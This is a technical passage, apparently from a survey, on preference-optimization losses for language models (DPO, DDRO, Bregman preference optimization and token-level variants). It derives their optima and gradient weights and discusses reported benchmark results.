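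To bring DPO into the same framework, Xiao and colleagues use contrastive predictive coding, which trains a model to tell a genuine item from a decoy. The chosen response is the genuine item and a sample from the reference policy is the decoy, so this again requires losers drawn from $p_{\text{ref}}$. Even with such losers, the formula for independent winners and losers gives the optimal policy as $p_{\text{ref}}\,(p^+/p_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$, which is $p^+$ only when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this policy would give response A in the three-response example a probability of 0.996.

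Direct imitation learning did well in experiments. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 46.3% before preference training, 38.7% after DPO and 49.0% after direct imitation learning. The probability of the chosen responses also fell less during training than with DPO. These results are good reasons to consider the loss, but benchmark scores can't show that the policy has converged to $p^+$, and the calculation above suggests that it would not.

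DPO can come close to imitation even with a small $\beta$. Pan and colleagues keep a fixed set of chosen responses, written by people or a stronger model, and use the current policy to generate new rejected responses throughout training. They show that for small $\beta$ the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately that of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

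The DPO formula leads to the same conclusion. Training comes to rest when the policy is optimal for losers drawn from itself. Replacing $p^-$ by $p_\theta$ in $p_\theta \propto p_{\text{ref}}\,(p^+/p^-)^{1/\beta}$ and solving for the policy gives

$$p_\theta \;\propto\; (p^+)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;(p_{\text{ref}})^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponents are 0.91 on $p^+$ and 0.09 on the reference, so the policy stays close to $p^+$. In the three-response example, the policy is (0.581, 0.305, 0.114). With fixed losers, the same $\beta$ put nearly all the probability on A. Fresh losers prevent this because any response that the policy overproduces soon becomes common among the losers.

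Pan and colleagues checked their result on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a model to judge answers against those of a strong competitor and corrects for length. The starting model won 12.7% of comparisons. After training on the UltraFeedback dataset, it won 35.8% with plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses and 37.6% with DPO and fresh rejected responses. After training on a smaller dataset, the figures were 18.7% and 19.0%. The two methods' scores on four other benchmarks were within a point of each other.

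They also varied the quality of winners and losers separately in standard DPO, using a reward model to grade the responses. With the worst responses always as losers, raising the winners' average grade from −4.90 to −0.93 lifted the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best responses always as winners, raising the losers' average grade from −8.54 to −4.18 lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 34.2%. The target $p_{\text{ref}}\,w^{1/\beta}$ could produce this pattern, so the results don't establish that DPO imitates the winners and mostly ignores the losers. As Pan and colleagues point out, two sets of losers may differ mainly in responses that are rare among the winners. Such responses have a low $w$ with either set of losers, so the optimal policy hardly changes.

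## Convergence to the distribution of good outputs

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) has a guarantee that DPO lacks. It is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data the policy converges to the good distribution $p^+$ whatever structure the annotators' preferences have.

An estimator is statistically consistent if its estimate gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the number of samples grows. The average height of a random sample is a consistent estimate of the average height of a population. But if the tape measure reads a centimeter too high, the average settles on a wrong value, and measuring more people doesn't help. In Higuchi and Suzuki's argument, the Bradley-Terry model is the faulty tape measure. The argument has four steps:

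1. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent some preferences, whatever rewards it assigns.
2. If people have such preferences, a method that assumes the model settles on a wrong answer, however much data it gets.
3. Good and bad responses have distributions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, however the annotators arrived at their labels.
4. If the reference policy is a mixture of these two distributions with a known share $t$ of good responses, then a loss computed from labeled samples alone can have its minimum exactly at $p_\theta = p^+$.

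### Cyclic preferences

Suppose that annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $2/3$. No rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score above itself. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every comparison. More comparisons do not reduce the resulting error of one sixth.

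*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people whose own preferences are transitive can have cyclic preferences as a group. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *REBEL* (2024) mentions a second cause, which is that people may judge different pairs by different features, such as accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

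According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), under mild assumptions, the probability that a preference cycle exists approaches one exponentially as the number of responses grows. A language model can write so many different responses that they almost certainly contain a cycle. Bradley-Terry cannot represent cycles, so this is a solid case against it as an exact model. The result doesn't establish how often annotators encounter cycles or how much a policy loses by ignoring them.

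### Deriving the DDRO loss

DDRO starts from the mixture assumption, $p_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$. Dividing by $p^+$ and rearranging gives the bad-over-good ratio:

$$g^*(y|x) = \frac{p^-(y|x)}{p^+(y|x)} = \frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{p^+(y|x)} - t\right)$$

The only unknown on the right is $p^+$. Putting the policy in its place gives DDRO's model of the ratio:

$$g_\theta(y|x) = \frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{p_\theta(y|x)} - t\right)$$

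Multiplying this by $p_\theta$ yields an estimate of the bad distribution:

$$\tilde{p}^-_\theta(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x) - t\,p_\theta(y|x)}{1-t}$$

Every output of the reference policy is either good or bad, so the distribution of bad outputs is the reference distribution with the good part subtracted and the remainder rescaled. A single trainable network therefore describes both groups.

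The next step is to fit $g_\theta$ to the data. Higuchi and Suzuki measure the error with a Bregman divergence, and one choice of convex function, $f(u) = u\log u - (1+u)\log(1+u)$, turns the problem into logistic regression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\log(1+g_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\log(1+1/g_\theta)\big]$$

If a classifier receives equal numbers of good and bad responses and assigns each a probability $1/(1+g_\theta)$ of being good, the first term is its average loss on the good responses and the second is its average loss on the bad ones.

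To find the minimum, take one response. It contributes $p^+\log(1+g) + p^-\log(1+1/g)$ to the loss, and the derivative with respect to $g$ is

$$\frac{p^+}{1+g} - \frac{p^-}{g(1+g)}$$

This is zero when $g$ equals the true ratio $g^* = p^-/p^+$. $g_\theta$ and $g^*$ are the same formula with $p_\theta$ in one and $p^+$ in the other, so they agree only if $p_\theta = p^+$.

The three-response example from the previous section had $t = 0.5$, a good distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a bad distribution of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and a reference policy of (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). Before training, the policy and the estimate of the bad distribution both equal the reference, so the ratio is 1 for every response and the loss is $2\log 2$, about 1.386. When the policy reaches (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the estimate of the bad distribution is $(0.7-0.6,\ 0.6-0.3,\ 0.7-0.1)$, or (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which is correct. The loss is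 then at its minimum, 0.990.

The derivation requires the mixture assumption to hold with the right $t$, samples drawn independently from $p^+$ and $p^-$, and a network flexible enough to represent $p^+$. It doesn't use paired outputs, rewards or a model of how annotators choose.

But a much simpler method is consistent too. Write $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ and set $t = 0.5$. The loss then takes the form given by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*:

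$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\log 2 - \log\rho\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\log 2 - \log(2-\rho)\big]$$

Apart from a constant, the first term is the loss for ordinary fine-tuning on the good responses. That loss alone has its minimum at $p^+$, without requiring bad responses or the mixture assumption. So consistency distinguishes DDRO from DPO, but not from fine-tuning on the good responses. The second term can add information about $p^+$ from the bad responses, so fewer good ones may be enough, but only if the mixture assumption holds. Otherwise the second term pulls the policy toward $2p_{\text{ref}} - p^-$, which then differs from $p^+$, and training ends in a compromise between the two.

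### Is the good distribution what people prefer?

A natural objection is that DDRO addresses a different problem, because it converges to $p^+$, which doesn't represent the preference cycle that made the Bradley-Terry model fail.

In the earlier example, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, which is why DPO left the reference policy unchanged. For the same reason, $p^+$ and $p^-$ both give every response a probability of one third, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and DDRO also leaves the policy unchanged. DDRO doesn't predict pairwise preferences, so it avoids the error in Bradley-Terry's predictions. However, annotators who had no preferences and chose by coin flip would produce the same $p^+$ and $p^-$.

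The two approaches are closer than the words "consistent" and "inconsistent" suggest. When both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, a response's share of the winners is twice its reference probability times its average win rate. Therefore

$$\frac{p^+(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = 2 \times (\text{average win rate of } y \text{ against responses from } p_{\text{ref}})$$

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) recounts that the best fit under the Bradley-Terry loss also orders responses by win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. On data of this kind, the targets of DDRO and DPO therefore promote the same responses in the same order, even if the preferences contain cycles, but they differ in how strongly they promote each response.

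Like DPO's result, DDRO's therefore depends on how often each response is sampled. If the reference policy generates A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10% of the time, A wins about 56% of its comparisons and B about 44%. The good distribution over A, B and C is then (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and DDRO favors A over B. If A is the rare response, DDRO favors B over C, and if B is rare, it favors C over A.

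The distribution DDRO converges to also depends on who does the labeling. Suppose that half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and that some users approve only of short answers while others approve only of long ones. If the first group supplies 90% of the labels, then 90% of the good responses are short, even if the two groups are equally large in the population. DDRO converges to that 90%, and more labels from the same users only bring it closer to that figure. Using comparisons instead does not solve this problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal the different types of annotators behind the data, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

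Some methods do represent the cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) use a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer, so its predictions need not fit a single ranking. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that with early models of this type, the computation needed to rank a set of responses grows with the square of their number, and 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. A developer also has to turn the cycle into a policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats the choice as a game between two policies, and the policy that no other policy beats on average writes A, B and C a third of the time each. DDRO gives the same answer when the responses are sampled equally, but the game's answer doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data.

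Ratio estimation doesn't require a model of how people choose between responses, but someone still has to decide whose labels to use, and for which responses.

### What the error bound guarantees

Real datasets are finite, so Higuchi and Suzuki also bound the error of the trained policy. In the form that Takahashi and colleagues give, the bound for $N$ good and $M$ bad responses is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[(p_{\hat\theta} - p^+)^2\big]\Big] \;\le\; \frac{2(1-t)^2}{t^2\, m_+^2\, \mu}\Big[\inf_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Breg}}(\theta) + 4C\,(\mathcal{R}_N + \mathcal{R}_M)\Big]$$

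The left side is the squared difference between the learned probability and the true one, averaged over good responses and over the datasets a developer might have collected. The first term in the brackets is the smallest Bregman divergence that the network can achieve, which is zero if it can represent $p^+$. The second term accounts for finite data. The Rademacher complexities $\mathcal{R}_N$ and $\mathcal{R}_M$ measure how well the family of models can fit noise, and they usually shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{M}$. The constant $C$ limits how fast the divergence changes with the estimated ratio, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the convex function $f$.

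The theorem assumes that the bad-over-good ratio is bounded. For the logistic choice of $f$, the curvature at $u$ is $1/(u(1+u))$, so $\mu$ is about 0.0001 if the ratio can reach 100, and zero if the ratio is unbounded. Assumptions like this are common in the theory of ratio estimation from finite samples. In simulations in *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025), conventional ratio estimation reliably identified which variables the ratio depended on when the ratio was bounded, but usually failed when it was not.

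The bigger problem is $m_+$, the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any response it can produce, over all prompts. Take a good response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5. Its probability is

$$0.5^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

So $m_+$ is at most this, and $1/m_+^2$ is at least about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. A squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. Leaving the other constants aside, $\sqrt{N}$ would have to be about $10^{60}$ and $N$ about $10^{120}$, which is far more examples than any dataset could contain.

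Even a much tighter bound on the same squared error would be little evidence that the policy has learned to produce good responses. If all good responses have probabilities near $8 \times 10^{-31}$, a policy that never produces any of them has an average squared error of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which is almost perfect by this measure.

This is a weakness of the error measure and not necessarily of the loss. With $t = 0.5$, subtracting the minimum of the loss from its current value gives

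$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\min} = \mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,p_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(p^-\,\|\,\tilde{p}^-_\theta)$$

For a policy that makes every good response half as likely as it should be, the first term is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, regardless of response length. If the true loss is close to its minimum, the policy is close to $p^+$, and this guarantee does not depend on $m_+$. One would still have to show that a low training loss implies a low true loss, which is hard when the loss has no upper bound.

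### Gradient spikes

The DDRO loss has no upper limit because it contains the logarithm of the estimate $\tilde{p}^-_\theta$, which is the reference probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ minus $t$ times the policy's probability $p_\theta$, rescaled. This estimate falls to zero when $p_\theta$ rises to $p_{\text{ref}}/t$ and is negative beyond that, so the loss is defined only while $p_\theta$ stays below $p_{\text{ref}}/t$ on the bad responses in the data.

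The good distribution never exceeds this limit, because $p_{\text{ref}}$ contains $t\,p^+$ as one of its parts. It equals the limit for any response that occurs only among the good ones, where $p^+ = p_{\text{ref}}/t$. The policy, however, can exceed the limit during training. In the three-response example, the limit for response A is 0.7, but DPO with $\beta = 1$ reaches a policy that gives A a probability of 0.854.

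Trouble starts before the limit. With $t = 0.5$, Chen and colleagues calculate that a gradient step pushes good responses up with a constant weight of 1 and pushes bad responses down with a weight of $\rho/(2-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is again $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$:

| $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ on a bad response | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, original loss | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 19 | 199 |
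| Weight, log-sigmoid patch | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A single bad response near the limit can outweigh a batch of other examples. A 100-token response reaches the limit if the policy raises the probability of each token by just 0.7%, which doubles the total probability. Bad responses can get close to the limit even though training pushes their probability down, because good and bad answers to one prompt share many words. Chen and colleagues find that the directions in weight space that raise the two answers' probabilities are typically positively correlated, so raising the probability of a good answer tends to raise that of the bad one too.

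Higuchi and Suzuki observed such gradient spikes when they trained models with the original loss. A common remedy is gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a certain size. Takahashi and colleagues explain that clipping isn't enough here because it rescales the summed gradient after a few extreme examples have already determined its direction.

### The log-sigmoid patch

To fix this, Higuchi and Suzuki pass each example's loss $u$ through $S(u) = \log\sigma(u)$. The slope of $S$ is $\sigma(-u)$, which is close to zero when $u$ is large, so the examples with the largest losses lose most of their influence. With $t = 0.5$, the weight on a bad response becomes $\rho/(4-\rho)$, shown in the last row of the table. At the limit, this weight is 1, whereas the original weight is infinite.

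$S$ is increasing, so a lower loss on one example still means a lower patched loss on that example. But training minimizes an average over many examples, and lowering the loss on some usually raises it on others. $S$ changes how much these increases and decreases affect the average, which moves the minimum. As Takahashi and colleagues point out, the consistency guarantee therefore no longer covers the objective that people use in practice.

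One can work out where the minimum goes. With $t = 0.5$, each response contributes $-p^+\log(1+\rho/2) - p^-\log(2-\rho/2)$ to the patched loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p_\theta(y|x) = 2\,p^+(y|x) - p^-(y|x)$$

provided that this lies between 0 and $2p_{\text{ref}}$ for every response. If a response makes up 55% of the good outputs and 45% of the bad ones, the patched loss leads to a policy that writes it 65% of the time. In the three-response example the formula would give A a probability of 1.1 and C a probability of −0.4, so the minimum lies at the edge of what is allowed, at (0.7, 0.3, 0). Response C, which was one in ten of the good responses, disappears. The patched loss overshoots $p^+$ in the same direction as DPO.

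The published objective also includes a term meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them, but Higuchi and Suzuki leave it out of the gradient for stability, so it has no effect on training. When Takahashi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DDRO, the gradients stayed small, but the probabilities of both good and bad responses moved far from their reference values.

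### Experiments with DDRO

Higuchi and Suzuki report that DDRO outperformed existing methods in their experiments. The experiments used the patched loss, so the results are evidence that this loss is useful in practice, but they are not evidence that the theorem applies. Measuring how close a policy gets to $p^+$ would require a simulated annotator whose good distribution is known.

Other groups have since tested DDRO too. Takahashi and colleagues compared it with KTO, the pointwise method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, on two datasets. The first has 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses, with only one response per prompt. The second has 6,750 of each, with a good and a bad response for every prompt, so it can also train DPO. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length and averaged over three runs:

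| Win rate (%) | KTO, one response per prompt | DDRO, one response per prompt | KTO, both responses | DDRO, both responses | DPO, both responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 16.0 |

DDRO is clearly better than KTO on the largest model and roughly equal to it on the two Qwen models. DPO beats DDRO on both Qwen models but loses to it on both Llama models. If the Bradley-Terry assumption were the main limit on DPO's performance, we would expect DDRO to win more consistently.

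On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.5% after DDRO and 19.0% after KTO when both methods used the dataset with one response per prompt. With the other dataset, it scored 69.9% after DDRO and 66.8% after KTO, so most of the gap on the first dataset comes from KTO's unusually low score there.

Chen and colleagues found that DDRO's results vary a lot between models. On Pythia 2.8B, it had the best average of the nine objectives they compared, 29.6 against 26.9 for DPO. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it ranked in the middle, at 45.3. On Mistral 7B, it averaged only 16.5, compared with 36.1 for the baseline model, and solved no problems on two mathematics benchmarks. Their formula for DDRO lacks the log-sigmoid patch, and if they trained with it in that form, exploding weights on bad responses could explain the low score. But DPO also did badly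 in this setting, averaging 24.3, so the training setup may be part of the cause. When they rescaled the gradients to balance the contributions of good and bad responses, DDRO's average rose to 36.3, about the same as the baseline.

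## How the choice of loss weights errors in the ratio

Higuchi and Suzuki built DDRO's loss from one convex function, and other convex functions give other losses minimized by the same policy. The convex function can also be varied in pairwise training, where DPO is one member of a large family. The losses in this family are minimized by the same policy but weight errors differently, so they produce different models whenever training does not reach that policy.

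### From a convex function to a loss

A Bregman divergence measures the error of an estimated ratio $R$ when the true ratio is $R^*$:

$$B_h(R^*\,\|\,R) = h(R^*) - h(R) - h'(R)\,(R^* - R)$$

The divergence is the gap at $R^*$ between the curve of a strictly convex function $h$ and its tangent line at $R$. The gap is zero when the estimate $R$ equals the true ratio $R^*$ and positive otherwise, because the curve lies above the tangent everywhere except where they touch.

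Three choices of $h$ are common. Logistic regression uses $\frac{1}{2}[R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)]$. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) uses $R\log R - R$, and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) uses $(R-1)^2$. ("Importance" is another name for a density ratio used as a weight.) The table gives the error for two estimates that are both half the true ratio:

| | Logistic | KLIEP | LSIF |
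|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio 4, estimate 2 | 0.109 | 0.773 | 4 |
| True ratio 40, estimate 20 | 0.147 | 7.73 | 400 |

LSIF weights the error on the larger ratio a hundred times as heavily as the error on the smaller one, while logistic regression weights the two almost equally.

Nobody knows $R^*$, so the divergence can't serve as a loss in this form. But suppose that $R^* = p/q$ and average the divergence over samples from $q$. The true ratio then appears in only one term that depends on the model, $R^* h'(R)$, and averaging $\frac{p}{q}h'(R)$ over $q$ is the same as averaging $h'(R)$ over $p$. Leaving out a constant, the result is

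$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[h'(R)\,R - h(R)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[h'(R)\big]$$

which requires only samples from the two distributions and the model's own ratio. For LSIF this is $\mathbb{E}_q[R^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_p[R]$ plus a constant. Half of that is Xiao and colleagues' direct imitation learning loss, with the winners as $p$ and the losers as $q$.

Kim and colleagues apply the same steps to comparisons, in a framework they call Bregman preference optimization (BPO). The true ratio is now the odds that annotators prefer the pair's loser to its winner. The model's ratio is $R = e^{-\text{margin}}$, taking the margin as winner minus loser. If $R = 0.1$, the model predicts the annotator's choice with odds of 10:1. If $R = 10$, it predicts the opposite choice with the same odds. Swapping the two responses turns $R$ into $1/R$, so the same pairs can supply both averages, and the loss for one pair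 is

$$\ell_h(R) = h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R)$$

With the logistic $h$, this is $\log(1+R)$, which is the DPO loss.

### Which pairs dominate the gradient

A training step on any of these losses raises the pair's margin, and only the size of the push depends on $h$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the weight that multiplies the gradient of the margin:

$$W_h(R) = R^2\,h''(R) + \frac{1}{R}\,h''(1/R)$$

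| | Logistic (DPO) | KLIEP | LSIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for one pair | $\log(1+R)$ | $R + \log R$ | $R^2 - 2/R$ |
| Weight | $R/(1+R)$ | $1+R$ | $2R^2 + 2/R$ |
| Weight at $R = 0.1$ (right, 10:1) | 0.09 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| Weight at $R = 1$ (undecided) | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight at $R = 10$ (wrong, 10:1) | 0.91 | 11 | 200.2 |

DPO's weight never exceeds 1, so no single pair can dominate a batch, and it fades to zero as the model learns a pair. KLIEP's weight has no upper limit on pairs the model gets wrong, and it levels off at 1 on pairs the model gets right. LSIF gives its smallest weights to pairs near even odds and larger ones to confident predictions, including correct ones. (Kim and colleagues plot the gradient with respect to $R$ instead. It lacks a factor of $R$, which makes DPO appear to favor pairs that the model already ranks correctly.)

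In every column, the weight at $R = 10$ is ten times the weight at $R = 0.1$. This holds for any $h$, because putting $1/R$ into the formula gives $W_h(1/R) = W_h(R)/R$. It also explains why all these losses have the same optimum. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability $P$. When A wins, training raises A's margin over B with weight $W_h(R)$. When B wins, it lowers that margin with weight $W_h(1/R)$. The pushes balance when

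$$P\,W_h(R) = (1-P)\,W_h(1/R)$$

and dividing by $W_h(1/R)$ leaves $R = (1-P)/P$, the true odds, for every $h$. With unlimited data and a model that can set each pair's margin separately, the choice of loss doesn't matter.

The same identity means each loss in the family is DPO with an extra factor $k$, which depends on how confident the prediction is but not on whether it is correct. For KLIEP, $k = (1+R)^2/R$, which is 4 at even odds and 12.1 at odds of 10:1 in either direction. For LSIF, it is 8 at even odds and 220 at 10:1. DPO is already a ratio estimator with the same target, so if another member of the family beats it, the gain is evidence for a better weighting and not for the ratio theory.

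### When logistic regression is the best choice

Minimizing the DPO loss is maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry model. If that model is correct, then by a classical theorem no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

One can calculate what the other losses give up. Suppose each pair has a longer and a shorter response. Annotators prefer the longer one with odds of 2:1 in half of the pairs and 10:1 in the other half, and the model has learned everything except a constant bonus for length. The variance of the estimated bonus is proportional to

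$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[k^2 v]}{\mathbb{E}[k v]^2}, \qquad v = P(1-P)$$

which is lowest when $k$ is the same for every pair, as it is in DPO. To match the precision of DPO with 1,000 comparisons, KLIEP needs about 1,265 and LSIF about 2,750. LSIF puts most of its weight on the 10:1 pairs, whose outcomes are nearly certain in advance and so carry less information.

The theorem no longer applies if the model can't represent the truth. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 2:1 each, and A to C with odds of 20:1. One score per response can't reproduce this, since it would make the last odds 4:1. If all three pairs are equally common, the losses settle on different compromises:

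| Odds | True | Logistic | KLIEP | LSIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, and B over C | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| A over C | 20 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 16.4 |

LSIF nearly matches the odds on the lopsided pair but doubles them on the other two. Only logistic regression reproduces each response's average win rate. None of the three answers is correct, and more data would not make them agree. Which is most useful depends on whether a developer cares more about clear preferences or close ones.

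In real datasets, most pairs appear once, with one label, so nothing in the data pushes the margin back down. As the margin grows, the DPO loss approaches zero and its gradient vanishes. The KLIEP and LSIF losses have no lower bound, because $\log R$ and $-2/R$ go to minus infinity as $R$ approaches zero. KLIEP's gradient weight stays at or above 1, and LSIF's increases the better the model has learned the pair.

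### Bregman preference optimization in practice

Kim and colleagues add a loss of their own, the scaled Basu's power divergence. Its convex function and weight are

$$h(R) = \frac{R^{1+\lambda} - R}{4\lambda(\lambda+1)}, \qquad W(R) = \frac{R^{\lambda+1} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}$$

The scaled loss equals KLIEP divided by 4 in the limit $\lambda \to 0$ and LSIF divided by 8 at $\lambda = 1$. The scaling sets the weight at $R = 1$ to 0.5 for every $\lambda$, so training starts with gradients of the same size as DPO's.

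The researchers first trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with answers from the model before preference training. Entropy measures how varied the answers are.

| Method | Win rate against preferred answers (%) | Win rate against starting model (%) | Entropy |
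|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5 | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-DPO (chi-squared) | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.37 |
| f-PO (Jensen-Shannon) | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |
| KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
| LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
| Scaled power divergence | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |

f-DPO replaces the KL penalty with another divergence, which changes the target policy, while f-PO keeps DPO's target and uses other divergences to match the policy to it. In the versions shown, both methods won more often but produced less varied outputs. The scaled power divergence increased both wins and variety compared with DPO. Two policies that had reached the same optimum would have the same entropy, so at least one of these training runs did not reach it.

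The test used 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about five points. The 57.0 is also the best result from eight values of $\lambda$, the worst of which gave 46.0. At $\lambda = 1$, dividing the LSIF loss by 8 raised its win rate from 50.5 to 56.5. This division changes neither the optimum nor the relative weight of any two pairs, so the ratio theory doesn't explain the gain. Chance may have contributed, because the optimizer, RMSprop, divides updates by the recent size of the gradients, which should cancel most of a constant factor. Without the scaling, training failed altogether for $\lambda$ of 1.2 and above.

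Kim and colleagues also stop $R$ from falling below 0.01, because very small values produced large gradients. Once a pair reaches that limit, it no longer affects training. At $\lambda = 1.2$, a pair just above the limit has a weight of about 63, so the pairs that affect training most are those the model already ranks correctly with odds of nearly 100:1. They observe that larger values of $\lambda$ spread the margins more widely and suggest that this explains the better performance.

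The gain was larger on Reddit summaries. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the scaled loss won 61.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries, against 47.0% for DPO, and produced more varied summaries. This run used $\lambda = -0.5$, which had done no better than DPO on dialogue (48.0% against 48.5%), so the best weighting evidently depends on the task.

At $\lambda = -0.5$ the loss reduces to $\sqrt{R}$, or $e^{-\text{margin}/2}$. This is the exponential loss of AdaBoost, a classification algorithm that has a reputation for being sensitive to mislabeled examples. At $R = 10$, the weight under this loss is 1.58, compared with 0.91 under DPO.

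### The 55.9% result on AlpacaEval 2

The best-known BPO result comes from training Llama 3 8B Instruct with $\lambda = -0.5$ on a version of UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
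| SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| BPO, built on SimPO | 55.9 | 51.5 | 38.0 |

This run uses SimPO's score, so SimPO is the fair comparison. SimPO has no reference policy. It scores a response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token and subtracts a fixed target margin, $\gamma$, from the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. BPO beats DPO by 7.7 points and SimPO by 2.2, so 2.2 of the 7.7 points come from the new loss. The standard error on BPO's raw win rate is 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for its Arena-Hard score, 35.5 to 39.7, includes SimPO's 36.5.

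The ratio theory doesn't cover this run. Kim and colleagues' proof that the loss can be computed from samples requires that swapping the responses turns $R$ into $1/R$. A fixed $\gamma$ breaks that symmetry, so the losses no longer share an optimum. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, odds of 2.33. If we balance the pushes as before, SimPO's logistic loss settles on odds of 4.18, while the $\sqrt{R}$ loss settles on 2.33 because $\gamma$ only multiplies that loss by a constant. Changing the convex function therefore changed both the target and the weighting, and we can't tell from the benchmark gain how much each contributed.

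A run on Mistral 7B gives cleaner evidence for the weighting, because it keeps DPO's ratio. Replacing the logistic loss raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%. However, *TokenRatio* reports that its reimplementation of BPO averaged below DPO on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, by 1.0 point on Mistral 7B and 0.5 on Llama 3 8B. Those benchmarks test different skills from AlpacaEval, so the results don't contradict each other, but the advantage is not general.

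### Ratios for individual tokens

*TokenRatio* fits a Bradley-Terry model of single tokens. At each position, it treats the winning output's next token as preferred to the losing output's and applies a Bregman loss to the ratio of their probabilities.

The two tokens follow different text, so their normalizing sums don't cancel as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The ratio therefore needs a correction factor for the difference. TBPO-Q, one of the paper's two methods, trains a small network to predict these sums. The other, TBPO-A, scores tokens by their advantage over the average token at that point, which replaces the sums with KL divergences that are easier to estimate. Training uses tokens only up to the length of the shorter response, so the remaining tokens of the longer one get no direct signal.

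Training used $\lambda = 0$ and a scale of 4, which makes the loss KLIEP divided by 4. The table shows averages over HellaSwag, ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K. TDPO and TIS-DPO are earlier token-level methods.

| Average score | DPO | TDPO | TIS-DPO | BPO | TBPO-Q | TBPO-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 70.5 |

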